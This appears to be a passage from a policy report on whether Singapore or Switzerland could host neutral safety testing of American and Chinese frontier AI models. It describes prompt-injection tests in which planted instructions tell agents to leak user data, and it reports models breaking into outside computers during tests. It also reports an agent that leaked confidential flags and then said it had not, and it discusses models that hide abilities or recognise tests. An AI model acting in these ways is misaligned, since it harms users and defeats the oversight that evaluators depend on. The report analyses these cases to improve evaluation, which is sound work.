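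| Singapore AISI | No known agreement on unreleased models | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, already on sale, in Google's double-blind trial |
| Swiss institutions | No known agreement | None known |

An agreement with Singapore AISI or a Swiss body could exist without being public. No Chinese developer is known to have agreed to give an unreleased model to either of them, or to CAISI or UK AISI. A tester needs no agreement to test an open-weight model after its release, but would need one to test it earlier.

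The British case may show that Washington will let foreigners test American models if an ally asks persistently, in which case Singapore could ask too. Singapore has some commercial influence, since OpenAI has promised to invest S$300 million there and Google DeepMind has opened a laboratory. But Britain barely kept its access despite a long alliance, a strong institute and ministers who made it a priority, which suggests that other countries may find access harder to get. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more restrictions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, according to The Next Web. If Washington sees AI that way, foreign testing can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

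It seems more likely that the second conclusion applies to a neutral host, because Britain was not asking to share anything with China.

A law that compels developers to cooperate would give a host more stable access to models than goodwill would. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. But RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to share with the office because it is a regulator. Singapore and Switzerland would face the same choice between compulsion and goodwill on a smaller scale. A host that cannot punish a developer may find it easier to borrow a model, but has no recourse if the developer refuses.

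### A first set of models

A host could start this year with two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and an American open-weight model for trying out the procedure on model weights. For a useful comparison, it would also need a closed American model without safeguards. It could not obtain the newest of these, but it might be able to obtain an older one.

Lending a closed model becomes less dangerous once an open-weight model can do the same harm, because an attacker can download the open one. By that standard, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, is a good candidate to lend for a hacking test. In Anthropic's own comparison, it did about as well as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. It also finished UK AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, The Next Web reports, while Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten.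 That 20-point gap could be chance, because with so few attempts its standard error is about 17 percentage points.

These results do not cover biology, so a loan should be limited to testing hacking. Anthropic would still lose a valuable asset if someone stole the weights. It could instead keep the model on its own machines and let the host's testers connect remotely. For a fair comparison, the testers would have to use the Chinese models through a similar connection, with the same tools and number of attempts. They could not retrain the American model, so the comparison would not measure how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

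The United States can already test GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at home, so it would still want something in return. A Chinese developer could offer the host its next open-weight model a few weeks before publication. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, and a similar pause would be long enough for a short test. A leak would do the company little harm, because it was about to publish the weights anyway. China would get an independent result on an American model without its filters, which Chinese testers cannot obtain themselves, and the United States would get a warning before an irreversible release. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, is known to have offered such an exchange, and both governments might have to approve it.

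## What Singapore's institutions can test

If Singapore had the models for such an exchange now, its safety institute could check how they respond to harmful requests in ten languages, because it has run such a test before. The institute has no published record of running the kind of hacking test that the exchange would be for, and Singapore's government does not claim that it has run one. Teo wrote on 2 October that the institute is working with foreign partners and private testers to build the country's ability to evaluate advanced AI, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*.

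### The institute and the foundation

Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). It became the AISI on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that organises the Singapore Consensus meetings. Testing was the first of four areas it took on, alongside safer model design, content assurance and governance.

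The Digital Trust Centre runs on a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022 and, according to The Edge Markets, was to cover five years. That is S$10 million a year, or about £6 million, for the whole centre, which also trains specialists and develops other technologies for digital trust. Singapore AISI's share does not seem to be public. UK AISI reported having about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Singapore AISI doesn't appear to publish a staff count, but about a dozen of the people credited in each of its two big joint tests seem to come from Singapore.

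The AI Verify Foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA. Its first members in 2023 included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese AI company SenseTime. The foundation's original toolkit tests conventional machine-learning systems, for instance by checking whether a model that approves loans treats men and women alike. A later tool, Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI), sends sets of prompts to a language model and scores the answers. Both tools are open source, so American and Chinese engineers can read the code before relying on the scores.

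Most of the foundation's work concerns products rather than frontier models. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025 to match testing firms with companies that already used generative AI. A tester examining a bank's chatbot checks whether it will reveal another customer's balance. Testing whether the model behind the chatbot could help someone break into the bank is a separate task that requires different people.

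The foundation's new accreditation scheme has the same focus. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has shown competence. On the same day in October, IMDA published a starter kit for testing AI agents, in which it tells companies to examine every step an agent took, not only its final answer. IMDA consulted firms including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

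### The multilingual exercise

Singapore has tested models with other governments mainly through the International Network, whose testing work it has co-led. After a small trial on a Meta model with American and British testers in November 2024, it led a much larger exercise on whether safeguards written mainly for English still work in other languages. Every founding member except the United States took part.

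*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) used 699 English prompts from public collections. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks or similar tricks, 148 concerned privacy, and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 each. The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests on Project Moonshot. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who spoke the language did the same.

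Humans judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were somewhat worse than in English, but within 10 to 15%. The models were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

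The automatic judge was less reliable than the headline figures suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, most often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful advice. Each score also comes from a single run, and most languages had few reviewers.

A smaller problem in the Cantonese test would matter much more in a test between the United States and China. The translators wrote the prompts for Hong Kong, but the reviewers judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. American and Chinese laws on speech differ on far more sensitive subjects, so a shared test would have to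 state which law applies to each prompt or drop the prompts whose answers depend on the law.

The two models were Mistral Large, from France, and Google's Gemma 2. Singapore did not test a Chinese model, although two of the ten languages were Chinese and Alibaba's Qwen models were free to download. The prompts are also public, so Singapore could still use them to test a Chinese model.

Participants in the exercise also had unequal control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Singapore built the tools, ran the models and led the analysis, while Kenyan reviewers labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili chapter. There is no record that Kenya had direct access to the models or the right to repeat the test. Neither the United States nor China would accept that position. Japan and Australia had a better one, since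 both reran the test in one language on their own systems. A host could offer the two powers the same arrangement.

### The exercise on AI agents

The network's next joint test had the same participants but examined models' actions instead of their answers. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both parts.

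For Singapore's part, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the model passed if it refused. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the model had to read contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group was innocent but vague, such as a request to email someone who shares a name with a colleague. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%.

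These pass rates are hard to interpret because scoring errors could make them either too low or too high. An agent that failed an innocent task because it called a tool incorrectly got the same mark as one that leaked a password, and roughly 30% of innocent tasks in English ended in some execution error. Some agents also passed only because they copied the planted instruction as ordinary text, without recognising it as an instruction. Some simulated tools were unrealistic too. An imitation of the search function on GitHub, a site for sharing code, did not accept the commands people normally use there, and the agents kept trying them.

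With 156 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/156), or 4 percentage points. That is small enough to tell these two models apart, but not two frontier models a few points apart. Seah and colleagues say their main purpose was to learn how to test agents, not to rank them.

Singapore had no listed role in running or analysing the hacking part. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran it on two open models, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The tasks came from two public sets, InterCode (79 problems) and Cybench (40). Without changes to the prompt, the better model solved about two thirds of the InterCode problems but only about a tenth of the Cybench ones. In CAISI's tests, even DeepSeek's V3.1 solved about four times that share of Cybench. The gap is too wide for the different settings alone to explain, so the models in the joint exercise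 were probably far weaker than those a neutral host would be asked to test.

Even this simpler kind of hacking test had many technical faults. A keyword search found signs of a problem with the test machines in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and that error alone ruined four attempts out of ten. If a host published such a score for a Chinese or American model, the developer could easily dismiss it.

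Seah and colleagues withhold the names of all the models, so readers can't tell whether any was Chinese. Withholding names helps institutes work together without embarrassing a company, but a test meant to reassure two governments has to name the models.

### One test in two laboratories

Singapore then repeated the leakage work on a smaller scale with South Korea's institute, this time to see whether two laboratories would get the same results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office tasks, six written by each institute. In one, an agent has to send meeting notes to everyone who attended, without showing the guests an internal remark that the company may sue them. Nobody attacks the agent in these tasks, so any leak is the agent's own mistake.

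Both institutes used the same three models, the same scoring criteria and the same model as judge, and each ran every task ten times. They built their software separately. This table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing:

| | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
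|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (closed) | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| Model B (closed) | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| Model C (open-weight) | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within 5 points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error is about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Model B leaked in none of its 60 runs in Singapore and one of 60 in Korea, so almost all of the gap comes from the other mistakes it made more often in the Korean set-up.

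Those two institutes trust each other and had agreed on nearly everything in advance. If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory got results 23 points apart for the same model, each side could easily attribute the gap to the other's motives. A neutral host could reduce this risk by giving both sides the same software to run, or by running each side's software itself and publishing both scores.

Baek and colleagues also show why testers need to read what an agent did rather than what it claims it did. A customer-service agent noted that it must not tell a customer about the risk flags on her account, then listed the flags in a message to her, and then reported that it hadn't revealed them. But Baek and colleagues had people check only a tenth of the runs and left the rest to the judge. As in the network's exercise, the models are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any were Chinese.

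### The red-teaming challenges

Singapore has also invited large groups of outsiders to attack models, a practice called red teaming. In the first challenge, in November 2024, more than 50 participants from nine countries tried to draw cultural stereotypes out of four models, none from a Chinese developer: Cohere's Aya, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and Singapore's own SEA-LION. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) notes that they succeeded more often in regional languages than in English.

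In the 2026 challenge, participants from 14 countries examined data leaks from AI applications. They found that security was inconsistent and that protection was inadequate in languages other than English, according to a summary the institute publishes alongside *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

A crowd is good at finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, particularly in languages that the developers do not speak. It is much worse at comparing two models, because one may have faced more persistent attackers. A host also could not invite volunteers from 14 countries to try to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a model.

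### What dangerous-capability tests require

UK AISI's tests of American and Chinese models this year give an idea of what a host would have to be able to do.

| Requirement | UK AISI | Singapore AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Practice networks for hacking | 32-step attacks on a simulated company | Simulated office tools; no published network attack |
| Biology and chemistry | A specialist team | No published test |
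| Access to secret information on threats | Works with Britain's security agencies | Not public |
| Computing power | Priority access to national machines | Not public |
| Testing before release | Several models this year | None known |

A cyber range, or practice network, takes much longer to prepare than a list of questions. Its builders have to install dozens of machines with accounts, passwords and plausible files, plant a chain of flaws that leads from one machine to the next, and reset everything after each attempt. They also have to check that the chain works, or they will repeat the "encrypt.txt" mistake on a larger scale. Singapore has people who can do this, though they work at other institutions. The Singapore University of Technology and Design runs a small working water-treatment plant on which researchers practise attacks and defences.

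Few people are qualified to judge a model's answers in biology and chemistry. A model may produce ten plausible steps for growing a virus, and only someone with laboratory experience will notice that the sixth would kill the culture. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, has chemists who analyse samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They would be well suited to this work, but a host that borrowed experts from a defence ministry would need to explain to the United States and China who else sees the results.

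Security clearance is a harder problem for a neutral host than for Britain. Singapore can clear its own staff to see its own secrets, but not American or Chinese ones. UK AISI can discuss classified threats with American colleagues, but Singapore would lose Beijing's confidence if it did the same. It would therefore have to write its test tasks from public information and its own agencies' knowledge, which would probably make the tasks somewhat less realistic.

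A host needs little more than an internet connection if the developer runs the model, but it needs considerable computing power to run the weights itself. The network's hacking exercise gave each model ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or almost 3 billion in total. A system that processes 5,000 tokens a second would need about a week for that, and a 32-step attack can use far more tokens per attempt. A government can afford this if Washington licenses the chips.

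Singapore's biggest weakness as a host may be speed. If a developer paused for two weeks before a release, as Z.ai did, the host would have to finish its tests in that time. The tasks in the Korea–Singapore test are set in November 2025, and Baek and colleagues' full report appeared in June 2026. That pace can work for research, but a warning has to come before the weights are public. Singapore would need tasks, machines and contracts ready before it knew which model was coming.

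Singapore has begun to build relationships with developers that might help with testing. Microsoft agreed in June to explore methods of testing frontier models with Singapore (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore on technical exchanges in October, but it does not include early access to Anthropic's models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

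### Keeping the models in, and paying if they get out

Several models accessed other people's computers while being tested this year, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. CNA reports that three cases involving Anthropic's models followed a configuration error that gave them internet access during a test. The Straits Times reports that an experimental OpenAI agent accessed non-public information in an Australian government system, and that Meta also disclosed an intrusion by its AI.

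OpenAI and Anthropic have far more money and engineers than Singapore AISI, a small university institute, and they know their own models better than any outsider. If they could not reliably contain those models, Singapore AISI should not assume that it can. The configuration error is the more useful warning for a host, because somebody had left a connection open and the model needed no ingenuity to get past the containment.

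The obvious precaution is to run hacking tests on machines with no internet connection, but tasks that need the internet can then fail. In one InterCode task in the network's own exercise, the agent had to download a file from a website that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. The host would have to copy every file and software package that a task might need into the closed network beforehand. It would also need someone watching who can cut the power, and logs on a separate machine that the model cannot alter.

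Singapore's published tests have mostly used local imitations of real services, which limits the damage an agent can do. The Korea–Singapore test also used some real services, including a workspace on Slack, an office chat service. In its flight-booking task, one agent added two flights to a real Google calendar without having seen confirmation that it had booked them. This was harmless because the traveller was made up, but a model that can attack networks should not be connected to real services during a test.

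A closed network would also rule out testing an American model that stays on its developer's machines in California. To test such a model, the host could let it send commands into the practice network through a single monitored channel, which is safer than an open connection but still leaves a way out of the network.

Singapore's position on liability is still vague. According to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, Tan Kiat How told parliament on 7 October that the government would "certainly welcome" companies taking responsibility when their models cause harm. That is a reasonable hope when a company runs its own model. But if a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory in Singapore because an engineer there had misconfigured a firewall, the developer would blame the laboratory, and the victim might be an American hospital. The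 damages could exceed the Digital Trust Centre's annual grant.

The Singapore government would probably have to guarantee the institute's liabilities before any developer lent it a dangerous model. The contract could make the host pay for containment failures and the developer pay for anything it had concealed about the model. It should also require the host to tell the American and Chinese governments about an escape at the same time and within hours, because whichever heard second would suspect a cover-up.

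### Standards

Singapore has a better chance of bringing American and Chinese testers together through standards work than through the International Network, which does not include China. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has national members from both countries, each with one vote on a draft standard. Singapore took part in an ISO meeting on AI in April 2026 that experts from both countries attended.

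A standard could settle some of the problems in Singapore's joint tests by requiring testers to count an agent's technical failures separately from its unsafe actions, report the number of runs, and have people check a minimum share of an automatic judge's decisions. Singapore has made these mistakes in public and documented them, so it has useful material for a draft. But ISO standards usually take years to write, and this year's best models may be obsolete by the time one appears. ISO members also won't publish a list of working attacks. Although a standard could specify how to run and report a hacking test, each laboratory would still need its own cyber range.

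### What Singapore could run now

Singapore could test the safeguards of American and Chinese models in several languages this year. It could start with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and one of OpenAI's open-weight models, using the existing 699 prompts in English, Mandarin and Malay, languages in which Singaporeans can judge the answers themselves. The three models would produce 6,291 answers in total. If two people each spent a minute on every answer, six readers would need about 35 hours each, so the work would fit into a two-week pause like Z.ai's. Public prompts may already be in the models' training data, so the test should include some new ones.

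It could also repeat the office tasks with named models and run public hacking benchmarks such as ExploitBench on downloaded weights inside a closed network. It could build on its small double-blind trial with Google to run question-and-answer tests of a closed model.

Singapore AISI could not currently run a credible test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack on a simulated company or help someone make a biological weapon, or deliver results from either test in the weeks before a release. The hacking test is more realistic to add, because Singapore already has network security specialists, and they could practise on downloadable Chinese models. The biology test would take longer to add, and the institute would first need to hire or borrow people who can tell a protocol that works from one that only looks plausible.

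## Switzerland and other possible hosts

Singapore has a safety institute with little published work on dangerous abilities. Switzerland seems to have no state body that tests frontier models, and it was not a founding member of the International Network. But it has a supercomputer that could run the largest open-weight models, and universities with experience of attacking AI systems. It also has a laboratory that analyses samples for the chemical-weapons treaty, the closest precedent for testing between hostile governments.

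### Machines and people

The Alps supercomputer in Lugano belongs to ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal technical universities. It has 10,752 NVIDIA processors with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each. A trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would fit on 11 processors, and 16 would leave room for long tasks. Running three such models at once, on 16 processors each, would use less than half a percent of the machine's processors.

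Containing the models would be harder. Scientists from many institutions use Alps, a research computer, so a host would have to isolate part of it before letting a model practise break-ins there. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), which draws on a roundtable and 52 written submissions, reports that some respondents complained that Switzerland has no large-scale AI computing certified for private or regulated work. An American developer would want at least that much security before it uploaded unpublished weights.

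ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne used Alps to train Apertus, a language model they released in September 2025. They published its training data and methods as well as its weights, so a tester can check whether a task was in the training data. That would make Apertus a good model for rehearsing a test, but it is far from the frontier. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a sixteenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> at which the abandoned American rule on exporting weights would have applied.

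Swiss researchers have more to offer as testers. In 2024 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, which measures how often an attacker can hijack an agent during 97 everyday tasks. CAISI's predecessor built on AgentDojo for its own hijacking tests a few months later. Also in 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, a Bulgarian institute and the Zurich company LatticeFlow AI published COMPL-AI, a set of tests based on the EU's AI Act, and ran the same tests on models from American, European and Chinese developers. The tests did not measure whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack.

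Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Huawei have all opened research offices in Zurich, which could make it easier to find the right engineer when a model fails to run. The offices have not led to any known agreement to lend a model to a Swiss institution.

The most likely basis for a Swiss testing body is the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) in Zug, a non-profit that looks for flaws in software and connected devices. In inside-it.ch's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, proposes that NTC become for AI what Spiez Laboratory is for chemical and biological hazards, an independent tester whose findings are accepted abroad. NTC's experience would help build a practice network for hacking tests, but the institute is not known to have tested frontier models.

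### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back-to-back with the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, called Geneva "the natural home for this work" because of its many international organisations. ISO, where American and Chinese experts already work on AI standards, is also based in Geneva.

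The official plans for the 2027 Geneva AI summit don't mention testing models. In August the Federal Council (2026), Switzerland's government, set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the communications office's page on the event, repeats them and announces preparatory meetings. The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, and expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs.

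The government's internal papers show that it also wants to protect Geneva's position. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) includes a June 2025 paper by the communications and foreign ministries. The ministries warn that UN headquarters is trying to move digital policy to New York, that Gulf and European states are trying to attract international organisations, and that American policy is shrinking Geneva's institutions. They present Switzerland as a bridge-builder and propose a meeting of ministers rather than heads of government, partly because security for heads of government would cost millions more.

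In July, Rösti said that Switzerland could give good advice as a neutral mediator, but that the United States would not wait for its recommendations, according to cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*. He also said he would regret it if risks dominated the end of the summit, and he wants companies to earn certificates for good practice. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* reports that he thinks much of the responsibility should lie with the companies.

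Parliament may push him further. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that in October members from all six parliamentary groups demanded that Switzerland do more than be a good host. Their motions ask the government to work for minimum standards on extreme risks, support an international network that provides independent evaluation and verification, and increase support for Swiss technical infrastructure. The Federal Council is willing to accept the motions but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*.

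A motion binds the government only if both chambers pass it, and the National Council, the lower house, has not yet voted. Even if these motions pass, the government could fulfil them by supporting testers elsewhere. The summit is more likely to help with methods than with tests. For example, one of the preparatory meetings could bring American and Chinese testers together to compare how they score the same open-weight model, which would not require a Swiss laboratory.

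### How Spiez Laboratory tests chemical samples

Spiez Laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is also one of the laboratories that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has designated to analyse samples under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other designated laboratories are in the United States, China and Russia.

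To keep this status, a laboratory has to do well in regular proficiency tests. The OPCW sends it samples without saying which chemicals they contain, and the laboratory has 15 days to identify them. It fails if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there.

In a real case, the procedure has roughly five steps:

1. Inspectors take a sample, seal it and record everyone who handles it. The inspected country may keep a portion for itself.
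2. The OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague splits the sample into portions.
3. It replaces the labels with codes and adds controls. Some are blanks, which contain nothing of interest, and others contain a chemical that the OPCW has put there on purpose.
4. It sends a set to at least two designated laboratories, without telling them which samples are controls.
5. It decodes their reports and compares them. If a laboratory misses the chemical in a control or finds one in a blank, the OPCW has reason to doubt its other results too.

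This procedure came under political attack in 2018. On 4 March someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British government scientists at Porton Down identified a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia. An OPCW team collected its own samples from 21 to 23 March, and on 12 April the organisation confirmed the British identification but didn't say who had used the poison.

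Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had obtained confidential findings from Spiez. He claimed that the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent that NATO countries had once held, and its precursor. He also said the nerve agent was present in suspiciously high concentrations. The OPCW replied on 18 April that the BZ precursor came from a control sample it had prepared to test the laboratory, and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury.

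The controls worked, but keeping them secret also made the dispute possible. Anyone who saw the laboratory's report without the key to the codes could present a control as evidence. An AI host could reduce this danger by announcing before the tests begin that every batch contains controls and publishing a hash of the key. If someone misused a leaked result, the host could release the key immediately, and anyone could use the hash to check that it hadn't changed.

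Spiez made its position harder by saying publicly, before Lavrov spoke, that it had no doubt Porton Down had identified Novichok. The statement was probably right, but a neutral laboratory shouldn't vouch for one side's results outside the official report. The laboratory also became a target for spies. On 13 April Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment beside the OPCW's headquarters, and said the men had planned to travel to Spiez. A host that held a frontier model's weights would be an even more valuable target.

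Before the OPCW published its findings, Russia asked the organisation's executive council for a joint investigation with Britain. China voted for the proposal, which lost by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Beijing might therefore want its own experts present at the testing, as well as independent laboratories.

### What carries over to AI models

Splitting a sample between two laboratories works even better with models than with chemicals, because a copy of the weights is identical to the original and the laboratories can test it as often as they like without using it up.

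Hiding the models' names and including a model with a known score could also make it harder for a host to favour one side. Suppose an independent secretariat sends the host six models labelled only with codes: two copies of an American model, two of a Chinese model and two of an older model that completed an average of 30 out of 100 hacking tasks in many earlier runs. The standard error of a score of 30 is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The secretariat rejects the batch if the older model scores below 21 or above 39, which is about two standard errors from 30.

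A dishonest host that wanted to raise both American scores would have to pick the right two of the six copies, out of 15 possible pairs. If it picked both copies of the older model, their scores would no longer match the known result. If it picked copies of two different models, each would score differently from the other copy of the same model. If it picked both Chinese copies, it would raise the Chinese scores instead.

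This only works if the host can't tell the models apart, and it often could, because a model reveals much more about its origin than a coded vial does. Many models output their developer's name when asked, and models differ in writing style and in their answers about Taiwan. A filter can remove names, but hiding these differences is harder. For closed models, the secretariat could pass tasks and answers through a relay that hides which company's service is replying, although the speed of the replies might still reveal the company.

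The larger difference is that a chemical sample doesn't change its behaviour when it is tested, whereas a model may. If two laboratories find the same nerve agent by different methods, it is very unlikely that both are wrong. Agreement between two laboratories that a model behaves well would rule out some mistakes by the testers, but both could still be wrong if the model recognised their tests.

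Controls could at least reveal how serious this problem is. The secretariat could include a model deliberately trained to hide an ability and see whether the laboratory notices. Jordan Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI set up a similar contest in 2025, and the testers could not reliably tell which models were hiding abilities. Training a model on a correct answer often brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. A double-blind test would usually rule out this technique.

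A nerve agent also has a known chemical signature, whereas the secretariat would have to set the tools and number of attempts allowed in the tests before sending out the models. But an AI host could limit its reports as the OPCW did when it identified the poison and left governments to decide who was to blame. The host could report what a model did without deciding whether its developer should release it.

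The OPCW's report came 20 days after its team finished collecting samples. That was much less time than Singapore's published joint tests took, but longer than Z.ai's two-week pause. The OPCW could work this quickly because the laboratories, methods and legal mandate were already in place. No treaty gives anyone a comparable mandate to test AI models.

### What has strained Swiss neutrality

For Beijing, the most worrying precedent may be Crypto AG, a company in Zug that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had it weaken the machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists exposed the operation in 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind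 the company.

China never bought Crypto AG's machines, reportedly because it suspected Western involvement. It would have good reason to be equally suspicious of a Swiss laboratory that asked for the weights of Chinese models and promised that nobody else could read them. Switzerland could respond by letting Chinese engineers examine the laboratory's machines, since Crypto AG's customers had no effective way to examine theirs. Appealing to Swiss neutrality would not help, because that neutrality helped Crypto AG sell its machines.

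Another worry is that Switzerland may no longer be seen as neutral. It largely adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia put Switzerland on a list of unfriendly countries and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, arguing that it was no longer neutral.

Supporters of stricter neutrality proposed a constitutional ban on such sanctions. Their initiative would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war unless the UN had imposed them, and from cooperating with military alliances unless it was attacked or threatened with attack, according to the Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. Moscow urged the Swiss to vote for it, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. On 27 September, 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected it, Le News' *Swiss voters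 decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports.

The government can therefore continue to decide on sanctions case by case. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis insisted that the result was "not a vote against neutrality", and Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) quotes him without criticism. But a Chinese state agency's news report is weak evidence of whether Beijing would entrust a model to Switzerland. In a war over Taiwan, Switzerland might join Western sanctions while Chinese weights were still on a Swiss machine. A host agreement could reduce this risk by giving each developer the right to have its model deleted at any time, with American and Chinese witnesses present.

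Switzerland has not always followed the EU, however. It didn't adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. The US and China also held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their trade negotiators met there a year later to halt a tariff war. This record makes a strong case for Switzerland as a meeting place, but a much weaker one for Switzerland running the tests.

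American pressure could also affect a Swiss host. In August 2025 the United States imposed a tariff of 39% on Swiss goods. In November it agreed to lower the rate to 15% after Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in America. Alps depends on American processors, and the abandoned export rule of January 2025 would have capped Swiss imports at about 50,000 advanced chips over two years. That is nearly five times as many as Alps contains, so the cap would not have stopped a testing programme, but it showed that Washington could ration the hardware.

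In Swissinfo's *Global call for active neutrality launched from Geneva*, Nicolas Ramseier, head of the Geneva Centre for Neutrality, admits that it is becoming harder to get a neutral position accepted, but he thinks demand for neutral spaces is growing. Some respondents to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace preferred the term "structural credibility", which a country earns through institutions such as its financial regulator. The example of the Spiez Laboratory supports their view, since its standing rests on proficiency tests that any country's laboratory can take. A Swiss AI tester could earn trust in the same way.

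### The United Arab Emirates and Austria

Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the next AI summit after Geneva's, in 2028. The country has more money for computing than Switzerland and closer ties to American developers. OpenAI is a partner in a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. A university and a state institute in the city also train their own models. Russia and Ukraine have trusted the Emirates to broker exchanges of thousands of prisoners during their war.

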